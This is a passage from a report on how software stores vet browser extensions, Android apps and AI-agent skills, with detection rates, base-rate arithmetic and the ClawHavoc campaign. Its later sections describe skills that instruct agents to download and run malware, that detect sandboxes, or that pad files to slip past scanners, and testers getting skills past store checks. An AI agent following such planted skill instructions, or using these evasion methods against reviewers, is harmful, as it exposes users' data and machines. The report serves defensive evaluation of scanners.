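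Google does well in this comparison because it had caught all 13 first. But the researchers couldn't run the reverse test because Microsoft doesn't publish its reasons for removing extensions, so the study gives examples of what Edge missed but doesn't estimate how much Chrome missed.

It also gives the most recent breakdown of removals from the Chrome store. The data run to March 2025 and cover 216,299 removed extensions:

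| Reason that Google published | Share of removals | Extensions |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 71.6% | 154,848 |
| Unwanted software | 15.8% | 34,253 |
| Breach of store policy | 9.6% | 20,816 |
| Malware | 3.0% | 6,382 |

The first row mixes extensions that developers withdrew with extensions that Google removed without explanation, so the true number of malware removals could be higher than 6,382. The malware label is also not very stable. Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 extensions that returned to the store after Google had removed them as malware. Google last removed one of them, which unblocked a Chinese video site, in July 2024 without giving a reason, then changed its label to malware in March 2025. Moreno and colleagues found almost identical new-tab extensions with three different labels. They also examined 90 popular extensions labeled as malware and could not see why 29 of them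 had that label.

Researchers who searched ChromeStats in November 2023 found 10,814 malware removals, compared with 6,382 in the later count. Google may have relabelled some extensions in between, but nobody has explained the gap. Any median time to removal for malware depends on how accurately extensions are labelled.

### Why detectors do worse on new extensions

After their 2023 search, Rosenzweig, Dalla Valle and colleagues tried to build a better detector. In *It's not Easy* (2025), they trained three machine-learning classifiers on 7,140 extensions that Google had removed as malware and 63,598 that they assumed were harmless. One classifier looked at the code. Another used information about the extension, such as its permissions, its number of files and how many other extensions the developer had published. The third combined the two. On the fifth of the collection held back for testing,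 the combined classifier was right 98% of the time, with a recall of 95% and a precision of 89%.

Then they tried the classifiers on 35,462 extensions that developers had published or updated in 2023. The combined classifier could handle only 30,004 of them, because the code of some wouldn't parse. It had wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless extensions in the laboratory, so about 390 false alarms would have been normal, but it flagged 2,965 extensions. The researchers narrowed the list to the 1,131 that all three classifiers had flagged, inspected 200 of these by hand, and found 40 malicious extensions and 12 suspicious ones. In the laboratory, fewer than 2% of the extensions that all three flagged had been false alarms.

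Part of the reason is the base rate. One in ten extensions in the laboratory test was malicious, and the share in the real store is probably far smaller, which lowers precision even if the classifier is as accurate as before. But the classifiers were also less accurate on newer malware. Rosenzweig and colleagues retrained them without any malware from 2023, and the new versions missed 4% to 6% of older malware. They missed 54% of the 2023 malware when they used information about the extension, 79% when they used its code, and 66% when they used both.

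Engineers call this concept drift, meaning that the things a classifier learned to recognise change after its training ends. The researchers repeated the test year by year, training on past data and testing on the next year. The combined classifier held up in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 its precision fell to about 40%, and in 2022 to about 30%, while it caught only around half of the malware. Randomly splitting old and new extensions between training and testing hides the problem, because the classifier has then trained on examples from the test period.

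A classifier trained on removals also learns what malware looks like from extensions Google caught, so it will be best at finding more of the same and has no examples of the kinds Google overlooks. Some of those may be in its "harmless" training set, because the researchers assumed that anything still in the store after almost a year was harmless, although malware that Google eventually catches often lasts about that long.

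Antivirus engines were much worse. Rosenzweig and colleagues sent all 7,140 known malicious extensions to VirusTotal, which ClawHub also uses. Only 173 were detected by more than one engine, a miss rate of 97.6%. Moreno and colleagues looked up 5,647 extensions that Google had labeled as malware and found that VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them. VirusTotal also analyzes agent skills with a language model, so these numbers don't transfer directly to ClawHub. For an extension, though, a clean result from antivirus engines is very weak evidence of safety.

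Of the 1,131 extensions that the study's classifiers flagged, Google removed 28 as malware between November 2023 and May 2024 without help from the researchers. The researchers identified another 40 by hand, which were still in the store in May and had about 11 million users in total. So in six months Google found 41% of the 68 confirmed malicious extensions, all of which had already passed review. The true share may be lower, since nobody inspected the other 900 or so flagged extensions. These figures can't give a miss rate for the whole store, because the sample excludes extensions that the classifiers failed to flag and those that Google rejected at submission.

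Google replied in August 2024 and acknowledged some of the findings. By September 2025, it had taken down 17 of the 40 extensions. Developers had updated another 17, which then had 7.1 million users, and the remaining six were unchanged, with 93,000 users. Rosenzweig and colleagues calculate that 99% of the affected users are no longer at risk if the updates removed the malicious code, which the researchers did not verify.

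### Extensions that report on their users

The largest recent counts concern data handling. In the 2026 report *Spying Chrome Extensions*, pseudonymous researchers writing as qcontinuum tested whether extensions send out the addresses of the pages their users visit. They ran each extension in a separate browser, opened web addresses of increasing length, and recorded all outgoing traffic. An extension that only changes a page's colours should produce the same amount of traffic however long the address is. If the traffic grows in step with the address, the extension is probably sending the address somewhere. The test works even when the extension encrypts what it sends, as the theme manager Stylish did.

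The researchers scanned each extension for about ten minutes, using 930 days of processor time, and checked the flagged logs by hand to remove false positives. This left 287 extensions, with about 37.4 million installs in total. The researchers also planted their own addresses as bait, and outside companies' servers later visited those addresses repeatedly, which suggests that the data had been passed on.

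Not all of these 287 extensions are failures of review. The list includes Avast's security extension, which may need the addresses to warn users about dangerous sites, and an extension by the analytics company Similarweb that now requires users to tick boxes agreeing to the collection. A guardrail that sends each message to an outside provider would fail the same test, because its traffic also grows with the length of the message. The test can reveal that data leaves the browser, but a reviewer still has to compare that with what the developer disclosed and what the extension needs.

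According to ThaiCERT's *Warning* (2026), an alert from Thailand's computer emergency response team, 82 extensions with more than 6.5 million users were collecting and selling personal data. Twelve were ad blockers, with over 5.5 million users combined. In April 2026, 75 of the 82 were still in the store. The rules may have allowed some of this collection at the time, but since August 2026 the policy has barred developers from gathering viewing histories to sell as a sideline. An extension that passed review in April could therefore be rejected in September with the same code.

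On 1 September 2026 Google removed all remaining extensions that used Manifest V2, an older technical format, according to the forum post *Google removes all MV2 extensions from web store* (2026). Its successor, Manifest V3, stops extensions from downloading code after installation, which removes one way of hiding malicious behaviour from reviewers. The older studies drew much of their data from V2 extensions, so their figures may not hold for the present store. But by March 2024, 40% of the extensions Google had labelled as malware already used V3, a higher share than among those it removed for other violations.

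## Google Play and testing an app by running it

By running extensions and measuring their traffic, researchers found 287 that were sending out data about their users. Google also runs the apps that developers submit to Google Play. Of the checks that stores use, running the app comes closest to testing a guardrail, because how well a guardrail works depends on what it does when a message arrives.

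### How Google reviews an app

Google reviews the developer as well as the app. According to Google's *Cloud-based protections* (2020), a risk engine checks the developer's account, history, billing details and device information, and staff follow up on anything suspicious. Automated tools compare the app with known harmful apps, look for links between its developer and people who have published such apps, and run static and dynamic analysis.

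Static and dynamic analysis can each find some things the other misses. Static analysis can reach code that rarely runs, but it can't show what a server will send the app later. Dynamic analysis can show this if the server sends it during the test. Google runs apps partly to find attacks that need a server connection or that download more code after installation.

Machine-learning systems use hundreds of signals to rate each app and update on a scale from safe to harmful. Google publishes those rated safe and blocks those rated harmful. If the result is unclear, Google's security staff review the app by hand. So an app with unremarkable code that behaves well during its test could reach the store without a person examining it.

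Human reviewers also used AI tools in 92% of the cases in which they stopped a harmful app in 2024, according to Android Authority. In 2025 Google added its newest generative models to the review process to help them find complex malicious patterns faster.

### Google's own figures

Google blocked 1.75 million apps in 2025, down from 2.36 million in 2024, and banned about 80,000 developer accounts, down from 158,000 (both comparisons come from TechSpot). These declines could mean that Google's defences discourage bad actors, as Google says, but they could also mean that its review missed more harmful apps or that honest developers made fewer mistakes. Google has expanded the checks that let developers fix problems such as broken privacy-policy links before they submit. It doesn't publish the number of submissions, so readers can't tell whether the share it blocked also fell.

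According to Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019), "potentially harmful applications" that got through Google Play's vetting made up 0.04% of its downloads. Among devices that installed apps only from Google Play, 0.08% had at least one potentially harmful app, compared with 0.68% of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere.

The download rate had doubled from 0.02% the year before, but only because Google began counting click fraud in 2018, in which an app secretly simulates clicks on advertisements. Without click fraud, the rate would have fallen to 0.017%. Google's main harmful-app figures also exclude tools that users knowingly install to remove Android's protections, which it counts separately, and apps that collect a phone number or email address without consent, which it treats as "unwanted" instead of harmful. If a user installs an app despite a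 warning, Google drops that installation from its device figures.

Google's two 2018 rates also measure different things. If everyone downloaded 25 apps, each with an independent 0.04% chance of being harmful, about 1% of people would download a harmful app at some point, over ten times the 0.08% that Google found on devices. Harmful downloads may cluster on a few phones, and a scan finds only the apps that are still installed, after Google has removed others. Google's later measure, on the page *Android ecosystem security*, is a rolling 12-month share of devices with a harmful app installed from Google Play. It still counts only apps that Google's scanner, Play Protect, recognises as harmful.

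More sensitive scanners than Play Protect are available. The testing laboratory AV-TEST ranked Play Protect last of 11 Android security products compared from July to December 2025, though the lab said that it works well. Any harmful app that Play Protect misses lowers Google's published rate.

### Counts by outsiders

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used records from June to September 2019, covering 12 million Android devices whose owners had installed a security company's antivirus app. Whenever the antivirus looked up an app's reputation, it could also record which program had installed the app, so the researchers could trace apps to Google Play, other stores, web browsers or software that came with the phone.

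The researchers looked up a selection of the app files on VirusTotal and called a file unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. "Unwanted" covers malware and less dangerous nuisances, such as apps with abusive advertising.

Google Play was among the safest sources of apps, but it accounted for 67% of unwanted installations because it accounted for 87% of all installations. Of the distinct app files it installed, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% for other stores and 3.8% for files downloaded through a browser.

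The 0.6% is 15 times Google's 0.04%, for three main reasons:

- **What counts as bad.** About 60% of the unwanted files were not malware. Google's harmful-app categories leave out most advertising nuisances.
- **What goes in the denominator.** Google divides by downloads, and Kotzias and colleagues divide by distinct files. If a store has 99 harmless apps with 1,000 downloads each and one harmful app with ten, 1% of its files are harmful but only 0.01% of its downloads.
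- **Who decides.** Google relies on its own scanner, and the researchers relied on many companies' engines.

The engines miss some unwanted apps and flag some harmless ones. Kotzias and colleagues had VirusTotal reports for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, which lowers their estimate of how many devices encountered an unwanted app. The engines also flagged jiagu, a tool for scrambling an app's code, which they found on 577,000 devices. Malware authors often use such tools, but so do honest developers who don't want competitors to copy their work.

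The gap is even wider for devices. Kotzias and colleagues found that 18.3% of devices encountered at least one unwanted app, from any source, in four months. The share ranged from 10% to 24% depending on how many engines had to agree that an app was unwanted. Google's figure for all devices in 2018 was 0.45%. Google used a narrower definition and counted apps present when it scanned the phone, while the researchers counted every encounter, including apps that the antivirus then told the owner to remove.

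The broader definition, used by Kotzias and colleagues, is more useful for guardrails because it includes software that doesn't do what it claims, such as an ineffective guardrail. Google's main categories, such as trojans, spyware and phishing, don't cover this. Even under the broader definition, though, an antivirus engine would have to detect that the guardrail didn't work before it could flag it.

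Newer reports give counts without a rate. The security company Zscaler (2025) reported 239 malicious apps on Google Play with more than 42 million installs. The research drew on over 20 million requests that mobile devices sent between June 2024 and May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malware-Laden Apps Downloaded 42 Million Times From Google Play*. In April 2026, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee found malware called NoVoice in 50 apps with 2.3 million downloads, according to TechRepublic's *Android Alert* (2026). The largest recent count is for adware, software that makes money from intrusive ads. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (October 2026) links more than 1,900 adware apps to a single campaign across over 500,000 devices.

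| Source | Period | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018 | Downloads of harmful apps | All downloads from Google Play | 0.04% |
| Google | 2018 | Devices with a harmful app | Devices that used only Google Play | 0.08% |
| Kotzias and colleagues | June–September 2019 | Unwanted app files | Distinct files installed from Google Play | 0.6% |
| Kotzias and colleagues | June–September 2019 | Devices that met an unwanted app | 12 million devices, with apps from any source | 18.3% |
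| Google | 2025 | Apps blocked before publication | Count only | Over 1.75 million |
| Zscaler | June 2024–May 2025 | Malicious apps in the store | Count only | 239 |
| McAfee | Published October 2026 | Adware apps in one campaign | Count only | Over 1,900 |

Zscaler's large count is compatible with a small rate, since 42 million installs would be 0.04% of 105 billion downloads. Dividing the 239 apps by the 1.75 million that Google blocked would not give a miss rate, because Google's number includes every kind of policy violation and Zscaler's includes only the malware that its researchers found. Zscaler and McAfee also sell protection against malicious apps, so they have a reason to publicise high numbers.

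### Running an app step by step

Dynamic analysis takes four steps, whether the software is a phone app, a browser extension or an agent skill.

1. **Launch.** The tester installs the software in a sandbox. For a phone app this is often an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. Testers may add bait, such as fake passwords, to see whether the software takes it.
2. **Simulated input.** Most software does little until someone uses it, so the tester needs a stand-in for the user. Phone apps can get automatic taps and text, or a real person can try them out. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. SkillExplorer spoke to 30,801 voice-assistant skills in computer-generated sentences, and Hulk showed 48,332 browser extensions web pages that adapted to each extension. With an agent skill, an AI agent follows the instructions. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026),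 the agent also creates harmless dummy files when a skill needs something to work on.
3. **Observation.** The sandbox records what happens. The records in *The Devil Wears Markdown* cover the agent's actions, including any that the sandbox blocked, the programs that ran and the requests they made to the operating system, network connections, and changes to files.
4. **Verdict.** Software or a person compares the records with what the product should do. SkillExplorer, for example, checked whether the data that a voice skill asked for matched its declared policy.

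A tester running an agent skill also has to keep the agent's account of events separate from the records. If an agent reports that it refused to send a file, that doesn't establish that the skill sent anything or would have. *The Devil Wears Markdown* therefore treats the agent's statements as one piece of evidence and applies fixed scoring rules to reach a verdict.

A store tester could install Guardrail Bridge in a sandbox, switch on HTTP mode and send it a few messages. The network record would show each message going to the chosen provider, and a reviewer could compare that with the documentation. This would be direct evidence of how the plugin handles data, up to the point where the text leaves the machine. The test would also show which messages the plugin stopped. But if every test message is harmless, a good guardrail and one that lets everything through will produce the same record.

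### What a test run leaves out

Google began running submitted apps automatically in 2012, with a system called Bouncer. *Dissecting Google Bouncer*, a set of University of Auckland lecture slides on research done that year, describes the system as easily bypassed. Google's tools have improved since, but some limits apply to any test that works by running an app.

An app may behave harmfully only under conditions that don't occur during the test. Google Cloud describes gambling apps that pose as music players or casual games and open their gambling pages only in certain countries, so a test run outside those countries would show only the music player or game. Cao and colleagues (2022) studied malware from Google Play and found that one app often contains several harmful functions, each with its own trigger. Some triggers combine readings from the phone's sensors with random events.

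An app can also wait before it does anything harmful. A sandbox that runs each app for 15 minutes can't detect behavior that starts after a week, and a store with many thousands of submissions can't test each one for a month. The trigger may instead be a message from the developer's server, which the developer can hold back until the review is over.

Google responded to hidden gambling pages by returning to static analysis. Its Android security team developed methods that examine a whole program and all its conditions, including a branch that runs only in a particular country. This helps when the hidden behaviour is in the package, but not when it is on a server, as it is for a guardrail whose provider does the classifying. The provider could return careful verdicts during the review and poor ones afterwards without changing the plugin.

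An app may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. An emulator differs from a real phone in many small ways, and a malicious app that notices them can close. Legitimate apps look for emulators too, so checking for one isn't proof of malice.

Lastly, the simulated user may never reach the relevant part of the software. For example, a tester without an account won't find a harmful function behind a login page. Guardrail Bridge's two modes are documented, so a tester can know to try both, but a test in blacklist mode alone would show no messages going to a provider.

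Repeating the test helps with some of these problems. If a harmful function has a 50% chance of running in each test, the chance of seeing it at least once in five independent tests is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If it runs only in another country, the chance is zero however often the tester repeats the same setup. A clean run is therefore limited evidence, and *The Devil Wears Markdown* says explicitly that it is not enough to call a skill harmless.

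### SkillDetonate

ClawHub's scanner, ClawScan, reads skills without running them. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a system that runs skills and monitors what they do.

An AI agent loads the skill in a sandbox and follows its instructions, as a user's agent would. When anything in the sandbox tries to read a sensitive file, such as a stored login key, SkillDetonate returns a made-up marker instead of the contents. The agent never sees a real secret, so if the marker later appears in the agent's text, it must have come from that file. SkillDetonate also follows the marker between files and programs by tracking which program read and wrote which file, so it can keep following the data after a program encrypts it.

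Some skills write new instructions for themselves while they run, and a scanner that reads only the original package misses them. SkillDetonate has the agent carry out these instructions too. It then classifies a skill as malicious if the skill breaks either of two rules. Data from a sensitive file must not go to an outside server unless that server is on an approved list, and the skill must not write outside approved folders or install and run programs from untrusted sources.

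Ji and colleagues removed these features one at a time to see how much each contributed. Without the markers, the false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because a harmless skill that opens a sensitive file or connects to the internet then looks like one that steals data. Without the step that carries out new instructions, SkillDetonate caught 30% of the skills that unpack themselves while running, down from 95%.

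On a benchmark called SkillJect, the full system caught 97% of 450 malicious skills, made up of 150 attacks in their original form and two disguised versions of each. SkillDetonate also wrongly flagged three of 150 harmless benchmark skills, a false-positive rate of 2%. With only 150 harmless skills tested, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.4% to nearly 6%.

Ji and colleagues then turned to 703 malicious skills that attackers had published. SkillDetonate caught 87% of the 622 whose attacks they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. They said engineering reasons kept them from reproducing the other 81, but a store would have to vet such skills too. Counting all 81 as misses would lower the share caught to about 77%. A static scanner from Cisco caught 99% of the same 622 skills in their original form, but only about 10% after the researchers disguised them.

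SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate and 2% false-positive rate come from different collections, and Ji and colleagues report no false-positive rate for real harmless skills. That rate matters because most skills in a store are probably harmless. Suppose a store receives 10,000 skills and 1% are malicious. At the published rates, SkillDetonate would catch 87 of the 100 malicious skills and wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900, so only about 31% of the skills it flagged would be malicious. A store could give those 285 skills to human reviewers, which is much less work than reading all 10,000, but it couldn't sensibly block them automatically.

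In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to record. Ordinary malware testing doesn't have this problem. A cautious agent can make a dangerous skill look harmless, leaving users with less cautious agents without a warning. Other attacks failed because the attacker's server was gone or the skill needed an account or key that the researchers hadn't set up. A few ran past the 15-minute limit.

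*The Devil Wears Markdown* partly remedies this by counting blocked actions as evidence. If the skill leads the agent to try to send a password out, the attempt counts even though the sandbox stops it. But the agent still chooses which permitted actions to try. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent to carry out every instruction. They also suggest imitating the outside services that skills expect and running each skill several times with different prompts. They don't expect these measures to close the gap completely, since a skill can also include instructions to work out whether the agent is in a sandbox, or to stop.

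Running time is less of an obstacle than it may seem. SkillDetonate needs about 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner. One machine would take about 174 days to run 98,380 skills, and 100 machines would take less than two days. Liu and colleagues collected that many skills for an earlier study but ran only the 4,287 (4.4%) that static analysis had flagged as suspicious (*Beyond Maliciousness*). They never ran the other 94,093, which is the weakness that Gandhi and colleagues found in scanners that filter first.

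Like the static scanners, SkillDetonate could mistake a safety plugin for one that steals data. For example, a plugin that scans files for passwords and sends the text to an outside provider would break the rule on sensitive data unless the store had approved the provider's server.

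## How well agent stores detect malicious plugins

Agent stores mostly use scanners that only read a skill's files, which is faster and cheaper than running the skill before judging it, as SkillDetonate does. In 2026, several research teams measured how often these file-reading scanners are wrong. Nearly all of the data concern skills, but ClawHub puts plugins such as Guardrail Bridge through the same audit system, so the results are the best available guide to how a store would judge a guardrail.

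### The ClawHavoc campaign

In early February 2026, Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. According to SC Media, 335 of them seemed to belong to one campaign, which Koi called ClawHavoc. By 16 February the store had grown to more than 10,700 skills, 824 of them malicious, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). The newer malicious skills included fake security scanners.

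Many of these skills looked like useful tools with an extra setup step. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, this step was an instruction for the agent to run a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server. On Macs, the program was often Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that steals private data. The malware wasn't in the skill's files, so a scanner checking them for malicious code had little to find.

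Estimates of how common malicious skills were differ widely. Koi's first audit put the share at 12%. At about the same time, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk confirmed 76 among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%, in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*. The 76 is a minimum because they hadn't had time to check everything their scanner flagged. Eight of the 76 were still available on ClawHub when they published. Copies inflate such counts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, recovered 597 malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed duplicates.

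### What the stores run now

ClawHub responded with the VirusTotal scans and later added SkillSpector, with a language model deciding each skill's label. Koc and colleagues took a snapshot of 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. The model, GPT-5.5 in nearly every case, had labelled 61.9% of them clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. ClawHub considered only the 206 malicious skills bad enough to block.

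By the autumn, according to Yang and colleagues, ClawHub was also using AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent, alongside SkillSpector and its own fixed rules.

skills.sh doesn't host skills. It lists skills that stay in their authors' repositories on GitHub, and shows the results of scanners from three outside companies: Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket. These scanners run on the companies' own servers, so researchers can see the verdicts but can't inspect how the scanners reach them. Another store, SkillMD, runs Cisco's scanner along with SkillSpector. SkillsMP, which indexes over four million skill files, has no scanner at all.

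### Six detectors and 1,477 skills

Yang and colleagues tested six detectors. Stores use four of them, which were the only open-source detectors in use that could give a clear verdict. No store uses the other two. They assembled 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Attackers had published 243 of the malicious ones in real stores, and researchers had written the rest as test cases.

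Yang and colleagues relabelled 157 real skills that an earlier study had called malicious, and agreed on only 95. They left out skills whose intent was unclear and non-malicious skills that could still do harm. A store can't leave those out, so its task is harder than this test.

The detectors that use a language model ran with three different models. The table gives each one's best run, judged by F1.

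| Detector | Used by | How it works | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | ClawHub | Fixed rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | AI agent | 86.1% | 8.5% |
| SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | Rules and a language model | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | SkillMD | Rules and a language model | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skillscan-security | No store | Fixed rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
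| skill-vetter | No store | AI agent | 93.0% | 6.3% |

Cisco's scanner did best among the detectors that stores use, but the best detector overall was skill-vetter, which anyone can download from ClawHub. It is itself a skill, meaning a set of written instructions for a coding agent. Its best run cost about a tenth of a cent per skill, or roughly $100 for the 85,000 skills that the researchers collected from ClawHub, so price is unlikely to be why stores don't use it.

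ClawHub's rules caught 66 malicious skills, 61 of them from a single collection of real attacks. They caught none in four of the other six collections. The rules are only one input to ClawHub's final label, so these results don't show its overall detection rate. Yang and colleagues tested each detector separately, and no outside team has published a miss rate for the final label.

The choice of language model can matter as much as the choice of detector. SkillSpector caught 68.7% of malicious skills with Qwen3.6 and 94.2% with GPT-5.4, but its false-positive rate was 7% with Qwen3.6 and 22% with GPT-5.4. On one collection of real attacks, AI-Infra-Guard caught 73% with Qwen3.6 and less than 10% with DeepSeek-V4.

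A detector can give different verdicts on the same skill, even when it uses the same model. Yang and colleagues ran each detector three times on the same skills. In that collection of real attacks, AI-Infra-Guard's verdict varied between runs for about 64% of the skills, and SkillSpector's for about 57%. The overall scores were much steadier because errors in one run largely offset errors in another, but a user sees only the verdict on one skill.

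Skill-vetter's 93% also depends on the attacks in the test. Yang and colleagues later ran it on the 154 malicious skills in SkillSafetyBench, which they had not used before. With Qwen3.6, the model used for the 93% result, it missed about 109, or 71%. With GPT-5.4, it missed about 52.

### Why scanners miss attacks

In Yang and colleagues' main test, the four detectors or settings that used only rules missed malicious skills 1,935 times. In 1,120 of these cases no rule matched the harmful operation, and in another 482 the attack was written in ordinary language. Many ClawHavoc-style setup steps belong to the second group, because an instruction in ordinary language to download and open a program contains no command for a rule to match.

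Detectors that use a language model identified the attack but still let the skill through in 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector. skill-vetter dismissed its own correct finding in 151 of 177 misses. In 92 of them, it did so because the package contained no executable code, although an agent can do harm just by following written instructions.

Making a scanner stricter can also make it reject harmless skills. One rule in skillscan-security flags network access that the author hasn't declared. It flagged 48% of malicious skills but also 29% of harmless ones, so a store that blocked every flagged skill would reject many honest submissions.

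Cisco's scanner can miss attacks in long skills because it leaves out text beyond a size limit when it sends a skill to a language model. In 66 cases, neither the scanner's rules nor the model reported the attack. In 39 of those, the skill's main instructions exceeded the limit, so the scanner did not send them to the model.

### Why scanners flag harmless skills

Yang and colleagues also sorted 2,790 findings that led to false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned passwords, settings files or data that the skill stores for itself. Nearly half of these were ordinary interactions with an online service, such as logging in or sending data where the user asked.

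Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit. Over half of those operations used only local input, such as the user's own files, and most of the rest were scanner errors, such as a documentation example flagged as a command. Even a real weakness of this kind would be a careless mistake and would not make the skill malicious.

A further 12% concerned mismatches between a skill's description and its behavior. Some mismatches were real, often because the skill's author had exaggerated its abilities or requested too many permissions. In 39% of these findings, though, the scanner was wrong or had too little evidence.

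About 10% came from text that looked like an attempt to take control of the agent. One skill included an instruction not to ask for permission before starting phase 3 of a task. Its author only wanted the agent to continue to the next step, but a scanner flagged the instruction as bypassing the user's consent. Software installation accounted for another 9%, and files that the scanner couldn't fully examine for 6%.

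### How often scanners agree

For *Context Matters* (2026), Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues collected 238,180 skills from three stores and GitHub in spring 2026. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the skills it scanned, and ClawHub's own language-model scanner flagged 42%. On skills.sh, Gen Digital flagged 14%, Snyk 8% and Socket 4%.

These figures are several times higher for ClawHub than for skills.sh, but most of the gap seems to come from the scanners. When the researchers ran Cisco's scanner on both stores, it flagged 17% of the skills from ClawHub and 14% of those from skills.sh. VirusTotal's figure also changed a great deal. In Koc and colleagues' snapshot from the end of May, it flagged only 8% of the ClawHub skills for which it had a result.

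Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on 27,111 skills that all of them had examined. Of the 8,402 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 were flagged by only one, and just 33 were flagged by all five.

The three scanners on ClawHub disagreed just as much. For any two of them, at most 10.4% of the skills flagged by either were flagged by both, only slightly more than chance would produce. Only 468 of the 67,453 skills were flagged by all three.

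ClawHub's verdicts partly support OpenClaw's explanation that each scanner looks for a different kind of risk. Of the 206 skills ClawHub rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of those it rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. This makes sense if VirusTotal mainly finds known malware in a skill's files and SkillSpector mainly finds excessive powers. But ClawHub's model takes the scanners' findings as input, so its verdicts can't independently confirm them.

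Fifty of the 206 had no flags from any of the three scanners. ClawHub's model reached its verdicts on those 50 from other information, such as each skill's origin and moderation history. A user who runs an open-source scanner at home doesn't have that information.

Checking the project a skill comes from can also clear it of suspicion. Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare 2,887 of the skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged with the GitHub projects they belonged to. Only 15 still looked suspicious. Two reviewers also checked 18 flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them harmless.

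The comparison is quick and costs a cent or less per skill, but an attacker could pass it by writing a convincing project around a malicious skill. The model read at most 200 lines of the skill and the project's README, plus parts of up to three other files.

### Malicious skills in stores that scan

Wang and colleagues collected 150,108 different skills from seven stores and ran a detector that traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and code. It flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious. Of these, 262 came from three stores that already had security checks: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and seven from skills.sh. The stores had not yet confirmed the findings when the researchers published.

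Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, used a small language model to pick out the passages in each skill that most strongly influence an agent's behaviour, and a larger one to judge only those passages. They confirmed 131 malicious skills among 134,934 from three stores. Of these, 48 were on ClawHub and none were among the 2,512 from skills.sh. Eighty-two of the 131 hid the attack behind an ordinary purpose, such as backing up passwords.

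Etteib and colleagues also ran SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner on 65 malicious skills from their review. SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10, far fewer than in Yang and colleagues' test. The sample favours Etteib and colleagues' own methods, which had flagged every skill in it. The team also describes both tools as keyword scanners, so it may have run them without a language model.

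People found these skills hard to judge too. Two researchers read all 359 flagged skills in full and could not agree on 121. Etteib and colleagues left those out when they calculated a precision of 83%. If all 121 were harmless, the precision would be 47%, not counting the security-testing tools that they put in a separate group.

Unit 42 looked at ClawHub between February and May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were already running, and found five malicious skills that the store had not blocked:

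- Two posed as assistants for a stock-trading site and installed malware on Macs. They used the same kind of fake setup step as hundreds of ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub had given one of them a "Pass" and had no verdict on the other.
- One hid its malware download in a file padded to 22 MB, more than many scanners will read. The security company JFrog had reported it in March, but users could still install it in mid-May.
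- One gave financial advice that steered users to links that paid its author.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency for a scheme that benefited its operator.

Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so a miss rate can't be calculated from the five it reported. OpenClaw deleted all five after the report. Yang and colleagues also tested the padded skill, which got past SkillSpector, skillscan-security and ClawHub's rules. Trail of Bits got its own four test skills past ClawHub's scanning, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh, and made three of the four in less than an hour.

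### Base rates

In Yang and colleagues' test, 60% of the skills were malicious, as were nearly 96% of those that skill-vetter flagged. The share of malicious skills in a store is much lower. For example, a store might receive 10,000 skills, of which 1% are malicious.

1. There are 100 malicious skills, and a detector with a recall of 93.0% catches 93.
2. There are 9,900 harmless skills, and a false-positive rate of 6.3% means that the detector wrongly flags about 624.
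3. It flags 717 skills in total, so its precision is 93 out of 717, or 13%.

So about seven out of eight warnings would be false, even with the most accurate detector in the study. That share depends heavily on the base rate, and the counts above give several values for it.

| Share of skills that are malicious | Where the share comes from | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
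| 12% | Koi's first audit of ClawHub | 1,116 | 554 | 67% |
| 2% | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 186 | 617 | 23% |
| 1% | The example above | 93 | 624 | 13% |
| 0.3% | ClawHub's verdicts in May, and Wang and colleagues | 28 | 628 | 4% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row because almost all the skills are harmless in every case. An unchanged scanner that was useful during ClawHavoc can therefore produce mostly false alarms once the store has removed the campaign's skills.

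Cisco's scanner would do worse at a base rate of 1%. Among 10,000 skills, it would catch 95 of the 100 malicious ones but wrongly flag about 1,760 others, so its precision would be about 5%. ClawHub's rules would catch only about seven of the 100. They flagged none of the 591 harmless skills in the test, so their underlying false-positive rate is probably below 0.5%, or fewer than about 50 false alarms in 10,000 skills. A store could more safely let rules like these block skills automatically and use the more sensitive scanners to choose which skills a person should review.

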